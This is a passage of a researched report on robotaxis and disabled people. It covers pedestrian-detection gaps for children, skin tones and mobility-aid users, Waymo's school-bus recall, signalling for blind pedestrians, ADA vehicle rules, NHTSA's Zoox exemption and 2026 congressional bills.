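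A miss rate from a sample is an estimate. Its standard error, roughly how far the estimate is likely to be from the true rate, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the miss rate and n is the number of people. For the 200 children this is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 points, and for the adults it is about 1 point. The standard error of the gap between the two rates is √(3.2² + 1²), or about 3.4 points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

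Suppose the pictures also show 20 wheelchair users and the detector misses six of them. The miss rate is again 30 per cent, but the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20), or about 10 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, so the detector might miss wheelchair users as often as it misses the adults, or five times as often. Cutting the standard error to 2.5 points would take 336 wheelchair users. They would have to be different people, because a hundred video frames of one person give little information about how well the detector sees anybody else.

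Miss rates also depend on how confident the software must be before a detection counts. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that the ALFNet detector missed 7 per cent of pedestrians when they accepted every guess, and 61 per cent when they required a confidence of at least 0.75. A low threshold finds more people but also produces more false alarms, and repeated braking for false alarms is also dangerous. Miss rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the gap between groups within one study is more informative.

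### Skin tone

Wilson and colleagues took their images from BDD100K, a driving dataset filmed in New York and the San Francisco area. They sorted the pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict how easily skin burns. They tested eight versions of two standard detectors on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, and scored each version by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or raises false alarms.

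The software found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people about equally well but drew less exact boxes around darker-skinned people. When a box had to match the human-drawn one by 75 per cent, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At the usual 50 per cent threshold, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. Inexact boxes are a smaller problem than missed pedestrians, although they could lead a car to misjudge where someone is standing.

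Even the strict result is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculate that, with only 100 darker-skinned people, their score for this group could be off by as much as 17 points. They would need about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people to confirm a gap of five points. As a simple remedy, they also tried counting errors on darker-skinned people three times in the training loss. The strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, which narrowed the gap from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

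In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of eight detectors on 3,513 people, using the same skin-tone labels. The first version reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often. The revised version reports almost no difference, with miss rates of 30.15 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 29.71 per cent for darker-skinned people. Three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. The detectors and the number of labelled people are the same in both versions, so the change probably comes from how the team ran or scored the software.

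The best current evidence does not show that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often. But the labels leave out everyone whose skin tone the labellers could not make out, including many distant and badly lit people. A difference would be most likely to appear in those conditions.

### Children

The finding on children is much stronger, and it still held after the revision. Li and colleagues labelled the age of 20,115 people in 8,311 street pictures from three collections, one of which they split into day and night. Of these people, 591, or 3 per cent, were children. On average, the eight detectors missed 43.89 per cent of the children and 23.75 per cent of the adults, a gap of about 20 points. By the formula above, the standard error for the children is about 2 points. The miss rate was significantly higher for children than for adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector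 and dataset.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Children's rate ÷ adults' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

More accurate detectors have a larger relative gap between their miss rates for children and adults. Faster R-CNN misses far fewer children than PRNet, so it is the better choice for everyone, but it is five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. A company could improve its detector's overall accuracy and still have this gap.

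Size probably explains much of the gap. Children take up less of the picture, and the people all the detectors missed also tended to be small in the picture. If so, a car would detect most children as it got closer, but would have less distance to stop.

At night, the miss rate rose to 63 per cent for children and 38 per cent for adults. The main night-time dataset has only 68 children, so the figure for children could easily be off by several percentage points. Sex made no significant difference overall, but at night the detectors missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men. That difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

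These figures cover only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. A child stepping out between parked cars is harder to detect, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues came closer to testing that situation. They ran eight detectors, some newer than Li's, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities and checked which parts of each body were visible. Hiding a person's legs raised the miss rate more than hiding their head. With Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, a hidden knee raised it by nearly seven points and a hidden ear by less than three. The detectors also did worse on people seen from the side, as they are when crossing in front of the car, and on people standing with their legs together.

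Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not record disability, but their results suggest that the software may detect some disabled pedestrians less well. A wheelchair can hide part of its user's legs, and those legs never make the striding shape that the software detects best. Someone pausing with a walking frame also stands with their legs together.

### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Liu and colleagues made one of the few outdoor datasets that label mobility aids. They filmed volunteers in a Montreal car park from a four-metre pole and labelled more than 28,000 pictures, with separate categories for people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes. They trained seven detectors on most of the pictures and tested them on the rest.

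YOLOX, the best detector overall, did well on wheelchair users, with an average precision of 72.2 for people wheeling themselves, compared with 44.1 for pedestrians with no aid and 8.8 for cane users. The low score for cane users mostly reflects confusion with other pedestrians, as the software often detected the person but missed the cane, which is thin. A car would still detect a person, but would not recognise that they might be blind or need longer to cross.

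The good wheelchair result shows that detectors can learn to recognise wheelchair users when they have enough examples, but not how well they perform when their training pictures contained hardly any. The volunteers were also graduate students imitating disabled people, and a car's camera sits much lower than four metres. The dataset contains many pictures but few people. In one test video, 7,770 labelled boxes for cane users come from three tracks, so the figure for canes is far less certain than the number of boxes suggests.

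Wheelchairs vary a great deal. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, collected 467 pictures to test whether software could tell one kind of wheelchair from another, so that a vehicle could adapt to its passenger. The models did well on clear pictures and worse on heavily blurred ones. If a picture is blurred, a vehicle has time to take another while a passenger is boarding, but not when it may need to brake for someone in a wheelchair.

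Some disabled Londoners doubt that driverless cars will recognise them. Uber put 15 automated vehicles, each with a safety driver, on its London app in September 2026. In *Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people* (Giles, 2026), Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer who works on disability, said that "wheelchairs are often mis-categorised as bikes". Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University, also questioned how the cars would recognise wheelchairs.

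Wilk gave no figures, and no published test shows how often Uber's or any other company's cars make this mistake. The mistake is plausible, though, because a system with only a few categories for road users has to fit a wheelchair into one of them. It would matter even if the car always detected the person, because software that mistakes a wheelchair for a bicycle may predict that it will move faster than it does and keep going where a wheelchair user would stop and turn.

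### From a research detector to a whole car

The studies so far used single pictures from ordinary cameras. Most robotaxis also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Lidar works in the dark and does not detect skin colour, so it should help with some of the problems above. It helps less with children, who reflect few pulses because they are small.

Ma, Peri and colleagues tested pedestrian detection on the nuScenes driving dataset. An established lidar detector, CenterPoint, had an average precision of 81.2 for adults and 0.1 for children. After they changed its training and combined it with a strong camera detector, the scores rose to 89.2 and 32.1, and the score for pushchairs rose from 0.1 to 45.4. A child whom the software labelled "adult" counted as an error, so a score near zero does not mean that the lidar missed nearly every child. The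 combined system still did much worse beyond 30 metres, a distance that a car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers in under three seconds. It scored 37.0 for children within that range and 1.5 for those further away, compared with 90.2 and 63.9 for adults.

Thermal cameras may also help detect pedestrians, since people are usually warmer than the street. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) uses them to detect people with limited mobility, but at traffic lights rather than from cars. Thermal cameras can have the same weakness as ordinary ones. A study by Kim and others, cited in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), found that detectors combining thermal and ordinary images generalised poorly because their training data was imbalanced.

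A moving car gets many chances to see the same person. If a detector missed a child in 44 per cent of frames and each frame were independent, the chance of missing the child in ten frames in a row would be 0.44¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. Real frames are not independent, because a parked van that hides a child in one frame will probably hide them in the next, and a child's small size makes them harder to detect in every frame. The true chance lies between 1 in 3,700 and 44 per cent, and finding it would require tests on whole vehicles.

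Companies also train on far more data than university researchers have. For these reasons, the research miss rates probably overstate by a wide margin how often a robotaxi fails to see a child. But the gap in detection between children and adults may remain, because its causes, children's small size and the scarcity of examples of them in training data, apply to any system that learns from data.

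A car that detects every group of pedestrians equally well could still treat them differently when deciding whether to yield. Human drivers yield less readily to some pedestrians depending on race and sex, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* found that language models used for driving decisions can do the same.

### What the crash record shows

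Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars, over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company analysed its own record, but a modest error in the human benchmark could not explain a difference this large. Pedestrians in general are probably safer around these cars than around cars driven by people.

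The researchers broke the results down by type and severity of crash, not by the age or disability of the people hurt. Such a breakdown would reveal little so far, because the crashes are rare. Suppose a fleet injured ten pedestrians, and one pedestrian in 100 used a wheelchair. Even if wheelchair users faced five times the usual risk, the expected number among the ten would be about 0.5, and the most likely number would be zero. Testing detection directly would reveal a problem much sooner than counting injuries.

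Individual crashes can still suggest what to investigate. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), with which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation, reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. No detector could have seen the child through the SUV. The agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the crossing guard, double-parked cars and other children nearby, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

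### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and other traffic has to wait. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2,000 vehicles after media reports that a Waymo had driven around a stopped bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). School authorities in Texas then listed 19 such incidents and asked the company not to operate while pupils were travelling. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would agree. Waymo refused because it believed its latest software had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

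Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's account of the defect, shows that the cars detected the school buses and slowed or stopped, but then moved off while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo had programmed them not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users, and some cars then wrongly classified themselves as blocking the school bus. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it updated every car between 5 and 17 November.

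The report says the cars' sensors could still detect people while passing a bus. That lowers the risk, but the rule exists because a child can come out from in front of a bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see them in time. A test with a stopped bus probably would have found this defect, which a test of miss rates would have missed.

The problem continued after the update. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second of which involved a bus on a route for pupils with special needs. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents in question happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. *La NHTSA ouvre une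 nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) gives totals of 19 violations from Austin's schools and six from Atlanta's.

Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. That may well mean the software has improved, but citations miss some incidents. The first incident in Waymo's own recall report, for example, did not lead to a citation. A count of incidents from the buses' cameras or the cars' logs, compared with the number of stopped buses the cars met, would be more convincing.

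### How a pedestrian can tell what the car will do

People at a crossing often look at the driver to check that they have been seen. When a car has no driver, they have to judge from its movement or from an external signal, such as a lit strip, a symbol on the roof or a spoken message. Engineers call these signals external human-machine interfaces.

A light or symbol works for most deaf pedestrians but not for blind ones, who usually cross by listening to the traffic. Electric cars are quiet at low speed, so American and European rules require them to make an artificial sound. A blind pedestrian can tell from the sound that a car is near, but not whether it is giving way. A spoken message could make that clear, but in a busy street the listener may not know which car it came from, or whether the car in the next lane has also stopped.

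*Towards Inclusive External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Pedestrians with Vision Impairments* (Colley, Walch and colleagues, 2020) examined how autonomous vehicles can communicate with visually impaired pedestrians. After a workshop with six visually impaired people, the researchers ran a virtual-reality experiment with 33 participants, eight of them visually impaired. When every relevant car communicated, rather than just one, participants trusted and understood the signals more and found crossing less mentally demanding. This suggests that signals need a common standard, because a blind pedestrian cannot be expected to learn a different sound for each company. The sample is small, though, and mistakes in virtual reality carry no risk of injury.

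The two 2026 experiments on pedestrian signals mentioned earlier provide little evidence about people who hear nothing, because nearly all their deaf and hard-of-hearing participants used hearing aids or implants. A car cannot rely on its horn to warn such a person, and its cameras cannot detect that the person is deaf. The Montreal results suggest that it may also overlook a white cane. The safest approach is therefore to design cars as if any pedestrian might not have seen or heard them, and to make them slow down early enough for their movement to be clear. External signals can then add information for those who can use them.

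### Who asks for results by group

No regulator appears to require robotaxi companies to report how often their vehicles fail to detect pedestrians by age, disability or skin tone. The nearest equivalent is a test by Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their safety ratings, which checks automatic braking with a child-sized dummy that runs out from behind parked cars. The test makes carmakers prepare for this scenario, but it doesn't measure how often a car would miss children in ordinary streets.

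A rule on miss rates would have to specify the factors that affect them, such as the confidence threshold, the distance, the lighting and how much of each person is visible. It would also have to set a minimum number of different people in each group. In most towns, a company would not record 336 wheelchair users by chance, so it would have to recruit and pay them, or pool its recordings with competitors.

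## What does United States federal law require?

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) forbids robotaxi companies to discriminate against disabled passengers, but it lets them buy cars that a person seated in a wheelchair cannot enter. Federal vehicle safety standards do not require wheelchair access either, because they deal with crashes. In 2026 regulators exempted one robotaxi without a steering wheel from parts of those standards. Congress considered bills that year that would pay for research on wheelchair safety but would not require anyone to carry wheelchair users.

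### The duty not to discriminate

The Department of Transportation's regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act are in Parts 37 and 38 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 38 contains the specifications for ramps, doorways and wheelchair spaces. Part 37, *Transportation Services for Individuals with Disabilities (ADA)* (2024), determines who has to meet them.

The basic rule is that "No entity shall discriminate against an individual with a disability" in providing transport. It covers private companies that carry the general public "on a regular and continuing basis", including robotaxi operators. A subsidiary that carries passengers counts as a transport company even if its parent is mainly in another business, as with Zoox, which is owned by Amazon. A city permit doesn't make an operator a public body, which would have heavier duties.

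An operator may not charge extra for carrying a wheelchair user or require a disabled passenger to bring an attendant, even to fasten wheelchair straps. It may not turn people away only because a disability makes them behave in ways that annoy others. It must make reasonable changes to its policies unless they would fundamentally alter the service, and it must provide aids such as audio, braille, large print or captions. These duties suit blind and deaf riders fairly well, since most of what they need is information.

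These rules do less for a person who cannot leave a wheelchair. An operator may not deny disabled people its ordinary service if they are "capable of using that service". Someone who can move from a wheelchair to a car seat is capable of using a Waymo, so the company could not make that person take a separate van instead. If a person has to stay in the wheelchair and so cannot use the ordinary service, the company's obligations depend on what kind of vehicle it bought.

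Under federal law, taxi companies may not discriminate by "refusing to assist with the stowing of mobility devices", but a robotaxi has nobody to lift a folded wheelchair into the boot. A company could argue that nobody has refused to help, while a passenger could argue that the company chose to remove the driver and still owes the help. The passenger's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because without that help some people who can sit in the car cannot travel in it. Providing the help would be expensive, though, since someone would have to meet the car at both ends of the trip.

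### Cars, vans and larger vehicles

The Department's official interpretation, which Corada reproduces, is that "no private entity is required to purchase an accessible automobile". A taxi company may buy only saloon cars and does not have to add a van to make part of its fleet accessible.

FindLaw's *Purchase or lease of new non-rail vehicles by private entities* (2025) sets out the rules for companies whose main business is transport. When such a company buys or leases a new van with fewer than eight seats, including the driver's, the van must be accessible unless the company already gives disabled people equivalent service. The same rule applies to larger new vehicles that come on request. Larger new vehicles that run on a fixed route and timetable must be accessible regardless of what other service the company offers.

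The regulations define "bus" and "wheelchair" but not "automobile" or "van". This mattered little when most taxis were saloons and most vans were easy to recognise, but it matters more for a purpose-built vehicle with an upright body, sliding doors and no driver's seat.

Two more limits could help an operator. For transport companies, the rule covers only new vehicles, so a company that bought used vans would not have to make them accessible. The rule also applies only when a company "purchases or leases" a vehicle, and Zoox, which builds its own, could argue that it does neither. A court might well reject that argument because it would defeat the purpose of the rule, but regulators writing in 1991 had no reason to expect a taxi company that also made its own cars.

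A wheelchair user who relies on the general duty to argue that adding accessible vehicles is a reasonable change of policy must overcome the specific taxi rule in Part 37. Part 37 prevails where it appears to conflict with the Justice Department's broader disability rules. A claim that a company must arrange accessible rides with a partner is stronger than a claim that it must buy accessible cars, because the exemption covers only the purchase of vehicles.

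The exemption also has the odd effect that a hotel shuttle can face a stricter requirement than a fleet of thousands of robotaxis. Corada's *Section 37.171 Equivalency Requirement for Demand Responsive Service* explains that a business outside the transport industry, such as a hotel with a shuttle that comes on request, must provide equivalent service whatever vehicles it buys.

### How the equivalent-service test works

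Equivalent service lets an operator use other vehicles for disabled riders, as long as they get the same quality of service. FindLaw's *Equivalent service standard* (2025) lists what has to match. For rides on request, the factors are:

- response time
- fares
- the area served
- hours and days of service
- the availability of information
- the ability to make reservations
- limits on capacity or availability
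- any restrictions or priorities based on the purpose of the trip

The service must also be in the most integrated setting appropriate to the person's needs, so a separate van is harder to defend for someone who could ride with everyone else.

All of these are comparisons with the company's other customers. Under the Department's interpretation, in Corada's *Section 37.105 Equivalent Service Standard*, the rule does not set a maximum wait. A wheelchair user must get a van in two hours if other passengers do, but may have to wait a week and a half if that is how long the others wait.

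Suppose a robotaxi company's vans arrive in six minutes on average, at any hour, for $12. Its partner sends a wheelchair-accessible van with a driver for the same $12, but the van takes 25 minutes and the service stops at midnight. The accessible service fails on response time and hours, despite the equal fare. If the ordinary vans also took 25 minutes and stopped at midnight, the accessible service would pass on response time, hours and fare. The regulation gives no formula for comparing waits, so a company and a rider could still argue about whether eight minutes is equivalent to six, or whether averages should count when a few people wait an hour.

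Each time a company buys a vehicle, it must test again whether its present fleet would give equivalent service to the next customer who needs an accessible vehicle. It may not rely on the fact that nobody has ever asked for one. This makes sense, because people stop calling a service that cannot carry them.

Repeating the test should produce a mixed fleet that changes as the company grows. For example, an operator with 20 vans, two of them accessible, may buy an ordinary van next if all its passengers wait about 15 minutes. Suppose that after it adds several dozen ordinary vans, wheelchair users still wait 15 minutes while other riders wait six. The service is then no longer equivalent, so the next van must be accessible. However, if the operator stops buying vans, this rule does not require it to fix a service that has fallen behind.

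### A sedan, a four-seater and a shuttle

The table applies these rules to new vehicles that a private transport company buys.

| Vehicle and service | Must it be accessible? | Can equivalent service take its place? |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi sedan, on request | No | Not needed |
| Purpose-built four-seater, if it is an automobile | No | Not needed |
| Purpose-built four-seater, if it is a van | Yes | Yes |
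| Twelve-seat shuttle, on request | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve-seat shuttle, fixed route | Yes | No |

A company that uses ordinary cars, such as Waymo with its Jaguar, must let guide dogs in, make its information accessible and charge disabled riders no more than others, but it need not buy a car with a ramp. The human-driven accessible vans that Waymo offers in some cities therefore go beyond this purchasing rule, although state rules may be stricter.

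Zoox would have to provide accessible vehicles or equivalent service wherever it operates only if its four-seater counts as a van rather than a car. NHTSA (2026) called it a "passenger car" and the "Zoox sedan" when exempting the vehicle from parts of its safety standards. This helps Zoox but does not settle the question, because NHTSA was applying a safety law with its own vehicle categories. An advocate could argue that the vehicle is more like a small van because passengers sit face to face in a tall, boxy cabin. Waymo's flat-floored Ojai raises the same question. The Department of Transportation could answer it without waiting for a lawsuit by issuing a written interpretation of Part 37.

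A twelve-seat shuttle, which is neither a car nor a small van, needs a ramp or lift and a wheelchair space that meet Part 38 if it runs on a fixed route. Because the lift rules are written for an operator at the controls, a shuttle can be legally accessible and still need someone on board to work the lift.

When a city or transit agency hires a private company to run a service, it must ensure that the company meets the requirements that would apply to the agency itself, whatever kind of vehicle the company uses. For example, a transit agency that pays a ride-hailing company to serve a new area on request must ensure that people with disabilities get an equivalent service, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *What Are the Requirements for Demand-Responsive Service?* A robotaxi company whose cars are exempt when it sells rides directly could not rely on that exemption under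 such a contract. A transit contract is probably the quickest way for a local government to bring an all-sedan fleet under the equivalent-service test.

### Taking an operator to court

The Justice Department enforces these rules against private companies under its own regulations. Its 2025 lawsuit against Uber is the closest test of the Act for app-based rides. The suit concerns drivers refusing people who could have ridden in their cars. The regulations plainly forbid such refusals.

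A similar case against a robotaxi company would be easiest to win if it concerned an app that a blind person's phone cannot read aloud, an extra charge for an accessible ride, or a cabin where a deaf passenger cannot get help. A case about a car that passengers cannot enter in a wheelchair would be much harder, because the company would cite the automobile exemption. The plaintiff would have to show that the vehicle counts as a van, or that the general duty requires accessible rides even from a company that buys only cars.

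Riders may also have trouble getting their disputes before a judge. An arbitration clause in an app's terms sends disputes to a private arbitrator, which makes it harder for the passenger to sue and prevents courts from making rulings that would help everyone else, such as on the meaning of "automobile". In a letter to a House subcommittee, the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2026), a coalition of national disability organisations, asked Congress to limit forced arbitration in automated-vehicle services.

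### Why crash-safety standards do not fill the gap

NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover features such as brakes, mirrors, lights and crash protection. None of them requires carmakers to provide a ramp, a wheelchair space or controls that blind passengers can use. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, so a new robotaxi can go on the road without a federal official checking whether disabled people can board it.

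In 2019, a Senate committee report directed NHTSA to develop goals for future safety standards on the accessibility of automated vehicles, covering people with physical, cognitive, communicative and other disabilities. NHTSA responded with its *Research on the Accessibility of Automated Vehicles Report*, which describes research projects and consultations but proposes no accessibility standard. The agency acknowledged that its rulemakings on automated vehicles were "not specifically focused on accessibility". The closest was a planned notice on warning lights and messages, in which NHTSA wanted to know whether safety information reaches all occupants, including disabled ones.

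Part 595 of the regulations does mention disabled people, but it covers only changes to vehicles already built. Federal law normally forbids businesses to disable safety equipment that a standard requires. Part 595 exempts firms that modify a vehicle so that a disabled person can drive or ride in it. NHTSA proposed extending the exemption to raised roofs, which give wheelchair users headroom but may not meet the roof-strength standard, and to wheelchair carriers that block a reversing camera. It also proposed letting rental companies switch off a knee airbag while a customer uses hand controls.

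These exemptions help people who own a car and can pay a converter. A robotaxi passenger cannot have the car altered. The operator could, and Part 595 might make the conversion lawful, but it doesn't require one. Part 555, which lets a manufacturer request a temporary exemption from a standard, doesn't require accessible design either. NHTSA's report suggests that a carmaker could use it when a safety standard gets in the way of an accessible design. The first robotaxi company to receive a Part 555 exemption sought it to carry paying passengers in a vehicle with no driving controls.

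### Robotaxis without steering wheels

No federal standard explicitly requires a steering wheel, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Some rules refer to one indirectly, and others require equipment that only a human driver needs, such as mirrors and a brake pedal.

Zoox certified that its vehicle met all federal safety standards under what it called a reasonable and logical reading of them. NHTSA disagreed, holding that the vehicle needed certain hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. In August 2025 NHTSA let the company demonstrate its vehicles on public roads but not earn money from rides. On 30 July 2026 it granted a full exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility, brakes and crash protection, after finding that the vehicle is at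 least as safe overall as one that complies. The exemption runs until 31 July 2028. NHTSA announced a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, although ABC News reported it as 2,500 over the whole period.

The agency wants to make such exemptions less necessary. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) describes a proposal of 25 June to remove the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built exclusively for automated driving. The proposal was still pending when NHTSA approved Zoox's vehicle. Morrison said it would keep braking performance the same and drop only the design rule. The change would help Tesla's two-seat Cybercab. According to Bode (2026), in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*, NHTSA is investigating Tesla for putting Cybercabs on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process.

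### Did the approval come with access conditions?

*NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the many conditions NHTSA attached to the Zoox exemption. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times. The vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must report each month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA finds an imminent danger. Carrier Management (2026) adds that the remote operators must be in the United States and that Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public.

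Neither account mentions a condition on wheelchair access, accessible controls or alternative rides. The law firm's summary lists only key themes and could omit a smaller term, but the accounts would probably have mentioned a duty to carry wheelchair users, because it would have changed the company's business.

The agency had a chance to impose one in March 2026, when it asked the public what terms it should attach if it granted the application (NHTSA, 2026). In reply, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) supported the application, arguing that automated vehicles would expand mobility for older and disabled people. The American Council of the Blind (ACB) also supported it, describing the lack of accessible transport as one of the greatest barriers to work, education and health care.

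The case for access conditions starts from that argument. An exemption must be safe and consistent with the public interest. If better mobility for disabled people counts as a reason to grant one, NHTSA can fairly ask the company to show that disabled people are getting it. Companies also receive temporary exemptions while they are still scaling up, when changing the next version of the vehicle costs least. NHTSA plans to rewrite most of the standards from which it exempted Zoox. Companies will then no longer need those exemptions, and NHTSA will lose the chance to attach conditions to them.

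There are serious objections to making accessibility a condition of the exemption. NHTSA's job under the Safety Act is to prevent crashes and injuries, and a company could challenge a ramp requirement as outside that job. No universal docking system is on sale, so a strict condition would in practice mean refusing the exemption, and blind passengers would lose a service that the American Council of the Blind supported. Redesigning the Zoox vehicle could also take longer than the two years the exemption lasts.

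A reporting condition would avoid most of these problems. Zoox already sends NHTSA monthly data, and could add how many people asked for a wheelchair-accessible ride, how long they waited and how many got none. NHTSA could also require Zoox to publish a plan for an accessible model before renewing the exemption. Neither condition would get a wheelchair user aboard in 2026, but regulators would have figures to use when the exemption expires, and Zoox would have to consider wheelchair access while designing its next vehicle. NHTSA's willingness to regulate where remote operators are located makes it harder to argue that the agency can only attach conditions about the car's own equipment.

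### Research, prizes and what followed

Federal agencies have done more to fund accessible designs than to require them. NHTSA paid for the Michigan work on automatic wheelchair docking. It also started a project, involving the National Federation of the Blind and other organisations, on how automated vehicles should communicate with people who have sensory, cognitive or physical disabilities, from finding the car to leaving it. The Department of Transportation's Inclusive Design Challenge offered cash prizes for designs like the AVA app and May Mobility's docking system. A separate programme, ITS4US, made available up to $40 million for communities to help people complete a whole trip without gaps between services.

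In spring 2021, the Access Board, the federal agency that writes accessibility guidelines, ran a four-part public series on automated vehicles that collected problems and solutions from disabled people and companies. The series did not produce specifications for driverless cars. The Board is the obvious body to write them, since it drafted the guidelines behind Part 38.

NHTSA tied its accessibility report to Executive Order 13985, President Biden's order on equity in federal programmes. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the policy reason NHTSA had given for the work but did not by itself cancel any project. The docking research still needed new money in late 2025, and in February 2026 the disability coalition asked Congress to pay for staff at the Department and the Access Board to work on automated-vehicle accessibility. Companies and regulators can still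 use the published research.

### The 2026 bills in Congress

The main House bill on automated vehicles is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390; Bill Sponsor, 2026). Its purpose clause promises to improve "road safety, mobility, and accessibility". The operative sections cover safety requirements, testing, the ban on disabling safety equipment and the security of connected vehicles. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities told the subcommittee that the bill did not address access and safety for disabled passengers. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF, 2026) had made the same complaint about an earlier draft a few days before.

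The coalition also wanted Congress to restore a provision from earlier drafts that would have stopped states from issuing licences for fully automated vehicles in a way that discriminates against disabled people. Without such a ban, a state could require a licensed person in every automated car, which would prevent blind people from riding alone. Rep. Stanton's office (2024) had proposed a similar ban in the Autonomous Vehicle Accessibility Act, with support from Waymo and the National Federation of the Blind. The ban would benefit both companies and blind passengers at no cost to operators. In December 2025 the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2025) had asked the drafters to keep the provision, along with an advisory council that would include disabled people.

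A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it, although she still expected a bipartisan law. The bill would limit what states and cities can regulate. Federal law has no accessibility rule for robotaxi sedans, so if courts read that limit broadly enough to cover access, the bill could remove local rules that protect disabled passengers without replacing them.

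The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389) has gone further and does mention wheelchair users. One section would authorise research to keep them safe in motor vehicles, according to a memo from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026). The full committee approved the bill 48 to 1 in May 2026, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. It was to become part of the BUILD America 250 Act, the bill to renew federal funding for roads and public transport, which the National Association of Counties, or NACo (2026), puts at $580 billion over five years. The draft of that larger bill would require manufacturers of automated commercial vehicles to document that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver, including how it detects vulnerable road users.

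The coalition supported the wheelchair research but warned that "Research alone into wheelchair securement systems does not ensure a future" in which wheelchair users ride independently. The objection is sound because the Michigan team has already built a working prototype and nobody has been required to adopt it. The coalition also backed another bill, named after the cyclist Magnus White, on detecting vulnerable road users, including people in wheelchairs. That bill could begin to provide the separate tests for different groups of people that no regulator now requires.

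Disability groups attached their own draft bill. It would make the Department write rules on wheelchair securement, ramps, accessible controls and the detection of people using wheelchairs or service animals. It would also bar on-demand services from discriminating by offering no wheelchair-accessible option or by making disabled riders wait longer than others. The ban on discrimination would do the most in the short term, because it would apply something close to the equivalent-service test to companies that buy only cars, and they could comply with human-driven vans while engineers finish the docking equipment.

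According to Baker Donelson, congressional work on a national framework for automated vehicles appeared to have stalled by August 2026. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

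## What have American states and cities required?

States can decide who may run a robotaxi service on their roads, and can impose duties towards disabled passengers that federal law does not. California has relied on plans and reports. Nevada requires companies to supply a wheelchair-accessible ride on request. In Washington, DC, the city council has considered a quota of accessible robotaxis and is close to approving fines for taxi and ride-hailing companies that serve wheelchair users badly.

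| Rule | Who enforces it | Possible penalty | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety plans and data reports | Public Utilities Commission | Refusing or suspending a permit | No known penalty over disabled access |
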